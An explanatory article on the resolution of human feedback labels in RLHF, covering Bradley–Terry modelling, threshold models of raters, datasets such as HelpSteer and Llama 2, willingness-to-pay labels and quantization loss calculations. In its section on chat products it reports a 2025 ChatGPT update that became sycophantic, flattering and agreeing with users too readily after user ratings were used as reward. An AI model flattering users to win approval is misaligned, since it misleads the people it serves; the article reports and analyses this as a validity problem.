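# How finely to grade human feedback on AI behavior: binary, three-way and graded labels

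## What a feedback label records and which scales AI developers use

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. A developer asks people whether a chatbot's answer is good, or which of two answers is better, and uses many thousands of these judgements to change the chatbot's behavior. Developers adopted RLHF because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer or an engaging story, but most people can recognize one. The people who judge are called raters or annotators, and each judgement they record is a label.

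Anyone who collects feedback labels has to decide which answers raters can give. Raters could answer yes or no, choose among better, worse and about the same, or use a scale of five, eight or a hundred points. A finer scale can put more information into each label, but it can also take longer to use, and raters may apply the extra points inconsistently or each mean something different by them. Whether a finer scale is worth using depends a good deal on how the labels are used afterwards.

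### From labels to behavior

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other built-in reward. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the clip in which better things happened. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give scores that fit the contractors' choices so far, and a standard learning algorithm trained the agent to earn as much of this predicted reward as it could. The comparisons and the training of both networks went on at the same time. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, and a whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

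With language models, the steps usually come one after another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. The reward model is usually another language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. Finally, the first model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the raters in this last step, so the labels affect the first model only through the reward model's scores. If the labels leave out a distinction, the reward model has to infer it from other examples or it will miss it.

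Comparisons contain no scores, so the developer needs an assumption about how scores give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the rater's choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. A less probable choice therefore changes the scores more.

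This assumption about people could be wrong. Christiano and colleagues thought it too optimistic at the extremes, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. They assumed that one response in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to 71%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues compared the probabilities predicted by Anthropic's reward models with people's real choices. The predictions matched the choices very well for a model trained only on helpfulness data, but a model also trained on harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

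### Ratings, comparisons and levels

An absolute rating, such as a thumbs up or 4 out of 5, is a judgement of one output on its own. A comparative label records which of two outputs the rater judged better, and sometimes by how much.

Ratings and comparisons do not convert exactly into each other. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had raters do both for the same pairs of answers. Raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then compared the two. The difference between the helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the comparison (0.90), perhaps because raters had just rated both answers. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still consistently preferred one answer. In early experiments, the team also trained reward models on comparisons derived by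 subtracting one rating from the other, and these models did comparatively poorly.

Either kind of label can have any number of levels, and that number is the label's resolution. Binary labels have two levels (thumbs up or down; A or B), three-way labels have three (bad, fine or good; A, B or tie), and graded labels have more than three, in order. The finest graded labels come from sliders, on which a rater marks a point along a line with very many steps or no visible ones. The ratings in the PRISM dataset of 2024 are nearly as fine. Its users rated each of several answers on a scale from 1 to 100, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), so researchers can estimate the gap between any two answers to the same prompt. In another dataset, Community Alignment, users only picked the best of four answers, which leaves the order of the other three unknown.

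Much of this literature calls any graded question a Likert scale. Lambert, for example, uses the term for a single five-point comparison. That usage will probably persist, but strictly, a Likert scale adds up a person's answers to several questions about the same thing, a method that the psychologist Rensis Likert published in 1932. Five questions scored from 1 to 5 give a total between 5 and 25, and the errors on individual questions partly cancel in the sum. A single question has no such cancelling, so findings about the reliability of summed scales do not apply to it.

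### The threshold model of a rater

In the usual mathematical model of a rater, each output has a true value, and the rater perceives that value plus some noise from sources such as inattention and mood. The rater divides the range of possible values at cut points and reports the interval that contains the perceived value. A thumbs up or thumbs down rating has one cut point, and a five-point rating has four. In a comparison, the value being judged is the difference in value between the two outputs.

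Suppose a rater compares the same pair as before, with a true difference of 1 in A's favor, but now chooses among "A much better", "A slightly better", "B slightly better" and "B much better", with cut points at 1, 0 and −1. If the noise follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one), the four labels occur 50%, 23%, 15% and 12% of the time. The first two add up to 73%, the Bradley–Terry figure, because Bradley–Terry is the threshold model with logistic noise and a single cut point at zero. A finer comparison only adds cut points to that model.

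The noise makes the rater favor the wrong response 27% of the time, whichever levels the scale uses. The levels add a separate error, called quantization error, which is the difference between a perceived value and the level that reports it. For example, perceived differences of 1.1 and 4 are both recorded as "A much better". Adding levels can reduce only the quantization error.

Raters decide for themselves where one grade ends and the next begins, even when the grades are worded the same. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected comparisons through two vendors using the same six grades. One vendor's raters favored firm grades, most often near "better" for one response or the other, while the other vendor's raters clustered around the middle. The team suspects that the vendors train their raters differently, though easier prompts in the second group could also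 explain the difference.

### Reliability, agreement and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in labels that comes from real, repeatable differences between items. If a set of ratings has a variance of 1.0, and 0.6 of that reflects differences between the answers while the rest is noise, the reliability is 0.6. Asking people the same question twice gives a rough indication of reliability. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether users like chatbots to draw on remembered information about them. Ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later and picked the same side in 68% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons they had first labeled "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 they had first labeled "slightly better". The threshold model predicts a gap in this direction, but with so few comparisons, chance alone could produce one this large.

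Agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same label. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

Validity is how closely labels track the quality the developer wants to measure. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, but noticed that the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work. If every rater made that choice, and made it again a week later, agreement and reliability would be perfect, but the labels would still record whether an answer looked well sourced, regardless of whether it was.

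### What developers have collected

Any list of the scales in use is incomplete because developers publish little about how they collect human feedback. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare two clips and choose left, right, "tie" or "can't tell". They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded comparisons marked "can't tell". Five years later, Anthropic's crowdworkers marked each comparison on an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons for its chatbot. Raters had to pick an answer and then grade their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The grades evidently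 carried information, since Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better/unsure" pairs.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer series began in November 2023. HelpSteer2-Preference asked raters which of two answers was better and gave them three strengths of preference to choose from. It offered no tie option, because the team wanted to discourage raters from avoiding a choice, but raters could mark a pair as having no valid answer. The team averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and rounded the result. For 22% of the pairs the result was zero, meaning a tie, and the team left these out of training. HelpSteer3-Preference kept the same options and used them for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 raters.

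Chat products mostly collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the ChatGPT update of April 25, 2025 added these ratings as an extra reward signal. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this and had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Using the ratings as a reward raises a problem of validity, because a thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, and users can like an answer because it flatters them.

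Some rating scales shown to users are not used for training. Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code sometimes asks users how the session is going, and the vendor Agnost AI lists the options as bad, fine and good. Anthropic's *Data usage* page describes this survey as a satisfaction metric and states that the company does not train on the responses.

The newest published schemes show no trend toward finer scales. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs with four labels each. Raters could state a preference strength or a tie, and about 26% of the labels are ties. For the test set of *MER 2026* (2026), a challenge on recognizing emotions in video, raters chose between two descriptions or marked a tie. Three people judged each of 1,000 samples, and the organizers kept only the 380 on which there was consensus. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October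 2026) used a five-level scale with "about the same" in the middle.

| Year | Source | What raters could answer | What the developers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, tie, can't tell | Three levels |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Eight-point comparison | Binary, without the weakest grade |
| 2023 | Touvron and colleagues | A or B, with four strengths | Binary, plus a margin for strength |
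| 2024 | Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | Ratings from 1 to 5; six-level comparison | Both, with strengths as weights in the best version |
| 2025 | Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3) | Six-level comparison | Strengths as weights |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Thumbs up or down | An additional reward signal |
| 2026 | *MER 2026* | First, second, tie | Samples with consensus (test set) |
| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Five-level comparison | Binary, "much better" only |

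### Grades that end up binary

The right-hand column often lists a coarser scale than the column beside it. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found the same pattern across major published RLHF projects, whose developers collected labels on scales of 3 to 19 points and reduced them to two or three levels before training the reward model.

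One exception, which Kagrecha and colleagues don't mention, is the margin in Llama 2, which trained the reward model to score two answers further apart when the rater's preference was strong. Meta dropped the margin a year later, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) attributes the decision to diminishing improvements as the data grew. Another exception is NVIDIA, whose teams still give strong preferences more weight in training.

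Under the threshold model, merging "much better" with "slightly better" on each side in the example above leaves A ahead 73% of the time. This preserves the direction of each preference but not its strength. Keeping only the "much better" labels makes the data cleaner but exaggerates the gap. A then wins 50 out of every 62 comparisons, or 81%, and a Bradley–Terry model would infer a difference of about 1.4 when the true difference is 1. This kind of filtering also discards many labels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* started from 821 usable judgements and trained on 291.

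Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose among eight levels, then dropped the weakest grade and treated every remaining comparison as binary and of equal weight. For each pair, the reward model therefore received A, B or nothing. A question with three options would have produced much the same data if raters had used the middle option for the same pairs. The other five levels were worth asking for only if someone who uses the data later needs to know how much better the chosen answer was.

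## Deciding whether the labels must show how much better an output is

Every preference between two outputs has a direction, which is the output the rater prefers, and a strength, which is how much better the rater finds it. Binary comparative labels record only the direction. *ResponseRank* gives the example of someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. We can't tell from these two choices which preference is stronger. Finer grades on a comparison mainly record strength, which matters for some uses of the labels and not for others.

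### What each use of the labels requires

A support team that wants to block unacceptable answers needs only a pass or fail label for each one. The team will block a narrow failure and a terrible one alike, so a finer rating wouldn't change which answers it blocks. The hard part is agreeing on which answers are unacceptable, and adding levels to the scale doesn't settle that.

Labels that show only which answer is better are enough for choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that for this purpose a reward model's scores only have to put the answers in the same order as their true values. If three answers are truly worth 1, 2 and 10, scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice.

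Labels that only rank results are not enough when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* describes an AI system that must choose between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Suppose a good result is worth 3, a mediocre one 2, and the risky action goes wrong one time in ten. If the bad result is worth 0, the risky action is worth 2.7 on average and the system should take it. If the bad result is worth −100, the average is −7.3 and the system should choose the safe action. Comparisons of the results would be identical in both cases, because good still beats mediocre and mediocre still beats bad.

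Training a chatbot raises a similar problem, because the developer releases one model to answer every prompt. A change to the model can improve some answers and make others worse, so the developer has to decide whether the gains outweigh the losses. Counting how many answers got better and how many got worse is a poor guide to that decision if some improvements matter far more than others.

Finally, a developer may want to know how opinion is distributed, perhaps because the chatbot will answer questions on which its users disagree. Suppose four in five people value answer A 1 point higher than answer B, while the fifth values B 10 points higher. If they choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A gets about 58% of the choices, even though B is worth 1.2 points more on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calculates that, in the worst case when users differ, the best possible model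 gives them at least roughly β times as much value on average as the model that standard RLHF produces, where β measures how decisively people choose. A different training method reduces this ratio to about β/2 in the worst case, and no method that gets one comparison per person can do better.

An even split can also mean either that people don't care or that they are divided between strong opposing views. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single comparison per person cannot separate the two. A developer who wants to avoid polarizing answers needs to know which it is. One way to find out is to ask people how strong their preferences are. Another is to collect more comparisons from each person. In the models that Halpern and colleagues survey, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of voter and how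 common each is, under fairly mild conditions.

### The case that directions are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers who train chatbots on binary comparisons have been collecting the wrong kind of data. In their example, two models differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B has better wording on the other two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, even though Model A is better by 99.6 units overall.

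Their theorem generalizes the example. If the training data show only which of two answers to the same prompt is preferred, and not by how much, no training method can always select the model that the developer would most prefer, however many comparisons the data contain. The preferences in the theorem all belong to one person, so disagreement between raters doesn't cause the failure.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, one about medicine and one about spelling. The first model gives the better medical answer and the second gives the better spelling answer. Two developers agree on which answer is better for every prompt, but one cares more about medicine and prefers the first model overall, while the other cares more about spelling and prefers the second. Both would label every comparison the same way, so a training method would receive the same data from each and would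 have to return the same model to both. Whichever model it returned, one developer would have preferred the other model. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

Graded comparisons weaken this argument but don't remove it. If one developer marks the medical answer "much better" and the spelling answer "slightly better", and the other does the reverse, their labels differ and a training method could use that difference. But two developers could give identical grades and still disagree about whether one "much better" outweighs five "slightly betters". Any scale with a limited number of grades leaves some such trade-offs unresolved.

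The theorem shows that directions can fail, but not how often or how badly. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show how bad the worst case can be. They treat a language model as a collection of strategies for answering questions, and training as learning which strategy to use for which questions. The model can't tell all questions apart, so it has to use the same strategy for many of them. For any such model, and any training method that relies on comparisons alone, they prove that there are values for which the best achievable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and free of errors.

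The strategies most at risk are those that do well overall but rarely win individual comparisons. Zhao and colleagues think double-checking is one of them. They generated two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one in which the model checked its steps and one in which it didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, preferred the answer without checking in a substantial majority of cases. A rater comparing two correct answers sees the length that checking adds, but not the mistakes it prevents on other questions. People might choose differently from Gemini, but they could plausibly make the same choice.

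There is also some evidence that ordinary training improves results on some prompts at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the error on 100 held-out comparisons while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but the error on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it started. Some of those comparisons may have had doubtful labels, so the figure doesn't show how many important answers got worse.

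### What can be inferred from choices alone

The Bradley–Terry model seems to offer a way around the theorem. If raters sometimes pick the worse of two outputs, and do so more often when the outputs are close in quality, the share who pick output A shows how much better A is. A 73% share implies a reward difference of 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons with this kind of noise contain more information about the underlying rewards than noiseless comparisons, which reveal only the order. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes labels without noise.

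Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Zhao and colleagues show how much the form matters. They use a variant of the Bradley–Terry model in which the chance of choosing an output equals its share of the pair's total value. Raters then choose an output worth 0.2 over one worth 0.1 about 67% of the time, and they choose 0.8 over 0.4 just as often, although the second difference is four times as large. Under this variant, training on comparisons can still produce a model far worse than the best one available. Developers can't easily check which form of noise is in their raters' choices.

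Training sets also have far fewer comparisons per answer than the theory requires. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modeling with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots. The Arena data they describe include more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots, or over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical training set, each answer appears in only one comparison, and a single vote isn't enough to estimate a 73% share.

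A reward model can make up for this to some extent by pooling similar pairs. If raters nearly always prefer answers without a certain flaw, the model learns a large difference for that flaw even though no pair appears twice. In the simulations in *ResponseRank*, the sizes of the differences learned by standard Bradley–Terry training consistently correlated with the true ones. But pooling works best among outputs that raters have compared with each other. If raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't show whether a 1-point gain on a poem is worth as much as a 1-point gain on code, which a developer needs to know to make a trade-off between them.

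More data would not answer Whitfill and Slocum's best objection. Raters nearly always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and they nearly always prefer an accurate answer to one with dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size, because the share of choices measures how easily raters can tell which answer is better. A difference that is easier to see often matters more, but it doesn't have to.

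### Asking raters to put a price on the difference

Developers could instead ask raters to grade how much better the preferred answer is. Whitfill and Slocum reject this because a rating of 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a rating of 1, and a developer who has to weigh one large improvement against many small ones needs numbers that can be added up. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats grades as ordered categories, a standard statistical approach that doesn't assume they are equally spaced. But the threshold model can estimate the spacing only relative to the noise in raters' judgments, so it could still assign the same size to the spelling mistake and the medical error.

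Whitfill and Slocum use money instead. Their raters ranked two answers and then entered the most they would pay to get the better one, which economists call willingness to pay. A $5 improvement is supposed to be worth exactly as much as five $1 improvements.

Training adjusts the scores of the two answers so that their difference matches the stated amount. The penalty is the square of any mismatch, so if a rater would pay $3 and the scores differ by 1, the penalty is 4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this procedure always finds the preferred model if the payments are accurate and cover every prompt and answer, and if each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater.

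The team collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The labelers reported that naming an amount made each comparison take about 6–10% longer. For some labels, the team replaced dollar amounts with values relative to a reference improvement, which was set at 1. To put the labelers on a common scale, the team divided each person's values by the standard deviation of those values.

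Many of the labels look sensible. In one high-value pair (6.34), one reply listed common data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In one low-value pair (0.13), both replies explained the term "nuclear family" acceptably, but one was slightly more formal. But only one labeler priced each pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time, and Whitfill and Slocum don't specify whether this figure covers the amounts or only the choices.

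Whitfill and Slocum also present the distribution of payments as evidence against Bradley–Terry. The payments cluster more tightly around the center than a logistic distribution would, and the tails are thinner. This argument seems mistaken, because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in judging a given pair and allows the true differences to vary from pair to pair in any way. A dataset with many pairs of nearly equal outputs would produce a sharp peak even if the model were correct.

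Another concern is that the labelers never actually paid the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that stated and real payments are not very different. If labelers exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the trade-offs would stay the same. Exaggerating more for some subjects than for others would distort the trade-offs, and labelers might do this if, for example, they felt they ought to value medical accuracy highly. They were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and someone with no symptoms may not know what a correct diagnosis is worth to a person who has them.

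Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether the amounts people say they would pay measure importance. *LifeVal* (2026), which tests AI systems on everyday consumer tasks, ranked the tasks by how much people said they would pay for help with them. The rankings matched outside measures such as household spending and wages only moderately (R² of about 0.4). The team attributes this to willingness to pay measuring something different, which is plausible, since a lawyer's wage also depends on the labor market. But noise in the survey answers would also weaken the match.

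People can also put a price on a whole model. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and then stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, again hypothetically. They also ranked the chatbots and rated them on scales from 0 to 100. A price for a whole model includes the person's trade-offs between prompts, so it comes closer to the preference that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is about. It works well for choosing among four finished models, but it tells a developer little about which answers to improve.

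### Do models trained on payments turn out better?

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments, each comparing DPO on binary choices with a version of DPO that fits the payments.

The first used models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to judge which model they preferred overall. Labelers compared and priced the answers to each prompt, then chose between the models. Training adjusted a single number, which set the mix between the two models. It succeeded if it put more weight on the model the labeler preferred. Training on payments succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on binary choices succeeded in 83.3%.

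All of this gap comes from the 48 cases in which the two methods disagreed. Payments were right in 44 and binary choices in 16. (These add up to more than 48 because both models counted as right when the labeler had no preference.) In the other 353 cases, or 88%, the strength of the preferences made no difference to the result. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that stated payments contain information about trade-offs that binary choices lack. The result probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because the team piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results. If the same person priced the answers and chose between the models, as the description suggests, the experiment mostly shows that people's prices are consistent with their own later choices.

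The second experiment replaced the labelers with a reward model, whose scores served as the true values. The payment version received the exact difference between the scores of two answers, and the binary version received only which score was higher. The team trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on each kind of label. The payment version raised the average score over the starting model by 50% more than the binary version did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the binary version did after more than 14,000. The two versions did about equally well on pairs with small score differences, and the payment version's advantage grew as the differences got larger.

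Whitfill and Slocum conclude that strength labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many of them. The step counts support a ratio closer to one in seven, and only if labelers report differences without error, which real labelers would not do. The simulation also put binary labels at an unusual disadvantage. Bradley–Terry training infers strength from a real rater's occasional mistakes on close pairs, and the simulated choices contained no mistakes.

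The third experiment used the real payments to train the same language model, and its results were much weaker.

| Measure | Binary choices | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs ranked as the labeler ranked them | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
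| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Payments helped on the pairs that mattered more and did worse on questions of style, which fits the theory that training shifts effort from small improvements to large ones. But overall, neither model predicted the labelers' choices much better than a coin toss, and both did worse than chance on pairs that differed in substance. Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these results. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so that group may have been very small. The Arena-Hard result amounts to 55% more wins, but both models lost more than nine times out of ten.

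The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely the trained model stays to its starting point. With a looser setting, the model trained on payments predicted 65% of the labelers' choices and the one trained on binary labels predicted 50%, but with a tighter setting both predicted 34%. Although payments never did worse than binary labels on these overall measures, changing the setting affected the results far more than changing the labels did in the main experiment. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU.

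### Collecting strength for only some of the labels

A developer who needs to make trade-offs doesn't necessarily need to ask how much better one output is in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues point to a result from voting theory in which adding a small number of questions about strength of preference to ordinary rankings keeps the worst-case loss below a fixed factor. The number of questions needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from a thousand strategies to a million multiplies it by four. The result assumes accurate answers about strength, and it's unclear how well it carries over to real training.

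The extra information can be crude. Zhao and colleagues suggest that raters could flag especially poor answers or state the size of particular preferences. In the medical example, a flag for dangerous errors would be enough to make Model A's single win count for more than Model B's two. Developers can also supply some of the weights themselves, because the preference in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem is the developer's own. A developer who already knows that medical accuracy matters more than spelling can give medical prompts more weight without asking raters anything new. Weighting by category doesn't capture differences within a category, such as a dangerous dose against a missing caveat, so a rater's judgement of strength is most useful there.

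## Calculating what a coarse scale loses

A developer who wants labels to show how good an output is, or how much better it is than another, must decide how many levels to offer. The developer can calculate some of what a coarse scale loses before collecting any labels. The calculations use the threshold model and assume that a rater applies the same cut points every time, which makes fine scales look better than they are.

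### The error from rounding

Take a rater who perceives values without noise and uses levels that all have the same width, s. Each level stands for the value at its midpoint, so the quantization error lies somewhere between −s/2 and s/2. If the value is equally likely to be anywhere within the level, the average squared error is

(1/s) × ∫ e² de, from e = −s/2 to e = s/2, which equals s²/12

Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Five levels are each 20 points wide, so the mean squared error is 400/12, or 33, and a typical error (its square root) is 5.8 points. Ten levels reduce the typical error to 2.9 points.

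The total variance of the values is 100²/12, by the same formula. Dividing the lost variance by this total shows that a scale with N levels loses 1/N² of the variance. Two levels lose 25%, three lose 11% and five lose 4%.

These figures understate the error if most outputs are middling and only a few are very good or very bad. The values within a wide level then crowd toward one edge. The top and bottom levels also have no outer edge, so an exceptional answer can be far from the value that represents the top grade. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, calculated the true errors for a normally distributed value with a variance of 1. The best two-level scale has a spacing of 1.596, for which the rule gives an error of 0.21, but the true error is 0.36. With five equally spaced levels, the rule gives 0.059 and the true error is 0.082. Even with 36 levels, the rule's figure is 15%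 too low.

A more general formula, due to W. R. Bennett, allows levels of unequal width. But it also assumes many levels and negligible error from values beyond the ends of the scale, as Gersho points out in *Asymptotically Optimal Block Quantization*. Feedback scales usually have two to ten levels, so their loss has to be calculated exactly.

### The best case for a normally distributed value

Suppose the values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a two-level scale splits them at 0. The values above the cut average √(2/π), or about 0.80, and those below it average about −0.80. These averages are the best guesses after a thumbs up and a thumbs down. The guesses have a variance of 0.80², or about 0.64. The other 0.36 or so is variation among outputs with the same label, which the label can't show.

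There is no simple formula for three or more levels, so Max found the best scales by computer, using two conditions. Each level's assigned value must equal the average of the values inside it, and each cut point must lie halfway between the assigned values of the two neighboring levels. For five levels, this puts the cut points at about ±0.38 and ±1.24. The middle grade gets 30% of outputs, the grades next to it 24% each, and the end grades 11% each.

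The statistician David Cox (1957) had already studied a similar problem, asking how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. He gave recommendations for normally distributed values. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, shows that Cox's criterion amounts to minimizing the variance within groups, so the two approaches lead to the same cut points and losses.

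| Levels | Share of variance kept | Correlation with the exact value | Extra labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2% |

The second column is calculated from Max's errors, and the third is its square root. Going from two levels to three recovers almost half of what a binary label loses, while going from five to seven recovers very little. The eight levels that Bai and colleagues used could have kept at most 97% of the variance in what their crowdworkers perceived, and treating the comparisons as binary lowered that maximum to 64%.

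The last column shows how many more labels a developer needs to make up for the loss. Suppose the developer wants to know whether raters prefer longer answers. If exact ratings have a correlation of r with length, binary ratings have a correlation of 0.80r. The number of labels needed to detect a weak correlation is proportional to one over the square of the correlation, so the developer needs about 1/0.80², or 1.57, times as many binary labels as exact ones.

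Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, reached nearly the same figure with a standard sample-size calculation. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 needs 84 cases with the full scale, but 133, or 58% more, after splitting one variable at its mean. Cohen thought the loss might be somewhat smaller in real data, which are never exactly normal, but saw no reason to accept it when better methods of analysis were available.

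Splitting both variables costs more. If a developer compares thumbs-up ratings with an automatic pass-or-fail check, a correlation of 0.40 between the underlying values shows up as only 0.26, according to MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*. (Cohen's method gives 0.25, because it treats the two losses as independent.)

These losses can be easy to miss in a small pilot. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30 and split one variable at the median. Such a split lowers the correlation on average, but in 24% of the samples it rose by chance. A developer who tries both scales on 50 outputs and finds that the binary one works better therefore has only weak evidence for choosing it.

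### How noise limits the gain

Real raters also perceive values with noise. Suppose the noise has the same variance as the true values, which means a reliability of 0.5. A rater with an unlimited scale then reports a value that accounts for half of the variance in true quality. A coarser label accounts for half the share shown in the table, or 0.32 for two levels, 0.41 for three and 0.46 for five. Because the limit is 0.50, using more than five levels can add at most 0.04.

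Noise doesn't change the percentages in the last column, because it weakens fine and coarse labels in the same proportion. In this model, a developer with noisy raters still needs about 57% more binary labels than exact ones.

Mutual information puts the same limit in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For an unlimited scale, the calculation starts from the variance of the true value, which is 1 before the rating and 0.5 after it. With normal distributions, the information gained is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two variances:

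½ × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 0.5 bits

For a binary label with its cut point in the middle, half the labels are yes and half are no, so the label itself contains one bit of uncertainty. Some of that uncertainty comes from noise. An output that gets a yes with probability p leaves

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of uncertainty about its label even when the true value is known. This is a full bit when p is 0.5 and 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. Because the noise and the true values have the same distribution here, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across outputs. Averaging the expression over that range gives 1/(2 ln 2), or 0.721 bits. The label therefore carries 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits about the true value.

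*Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance* (McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott, 2007) gives a formula that includes this result. It models groups of sensory neurons, each of which fires when a noisy signal passes a threshold, but the same mathematics applies to people answering yes or no. The 0.279 figure holds even if the distributions aren't normal, as long as those of the signal and the noise have the same shape and width.

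Here a five-point label is also limited to 0.5 bits of information about the output, because it can't contain more than the rater's own perception does. Its nominal capacity is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. With the best cut points, it carries at least 0.44 bits. The labels would still look informative because the grades would have an entropy of about 2.2 bits, but at least 1.7 of those bits would be noise.

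The formula from McDonnell and colleagues gives 0.476 bits for independent yes-or-no labels from two raters on the same output, nearly as much as one rating on an unlimited scale. Five raters' labels carry 0.860 bits. Whether a developer should add levels or raters therefore depends on what each costs.

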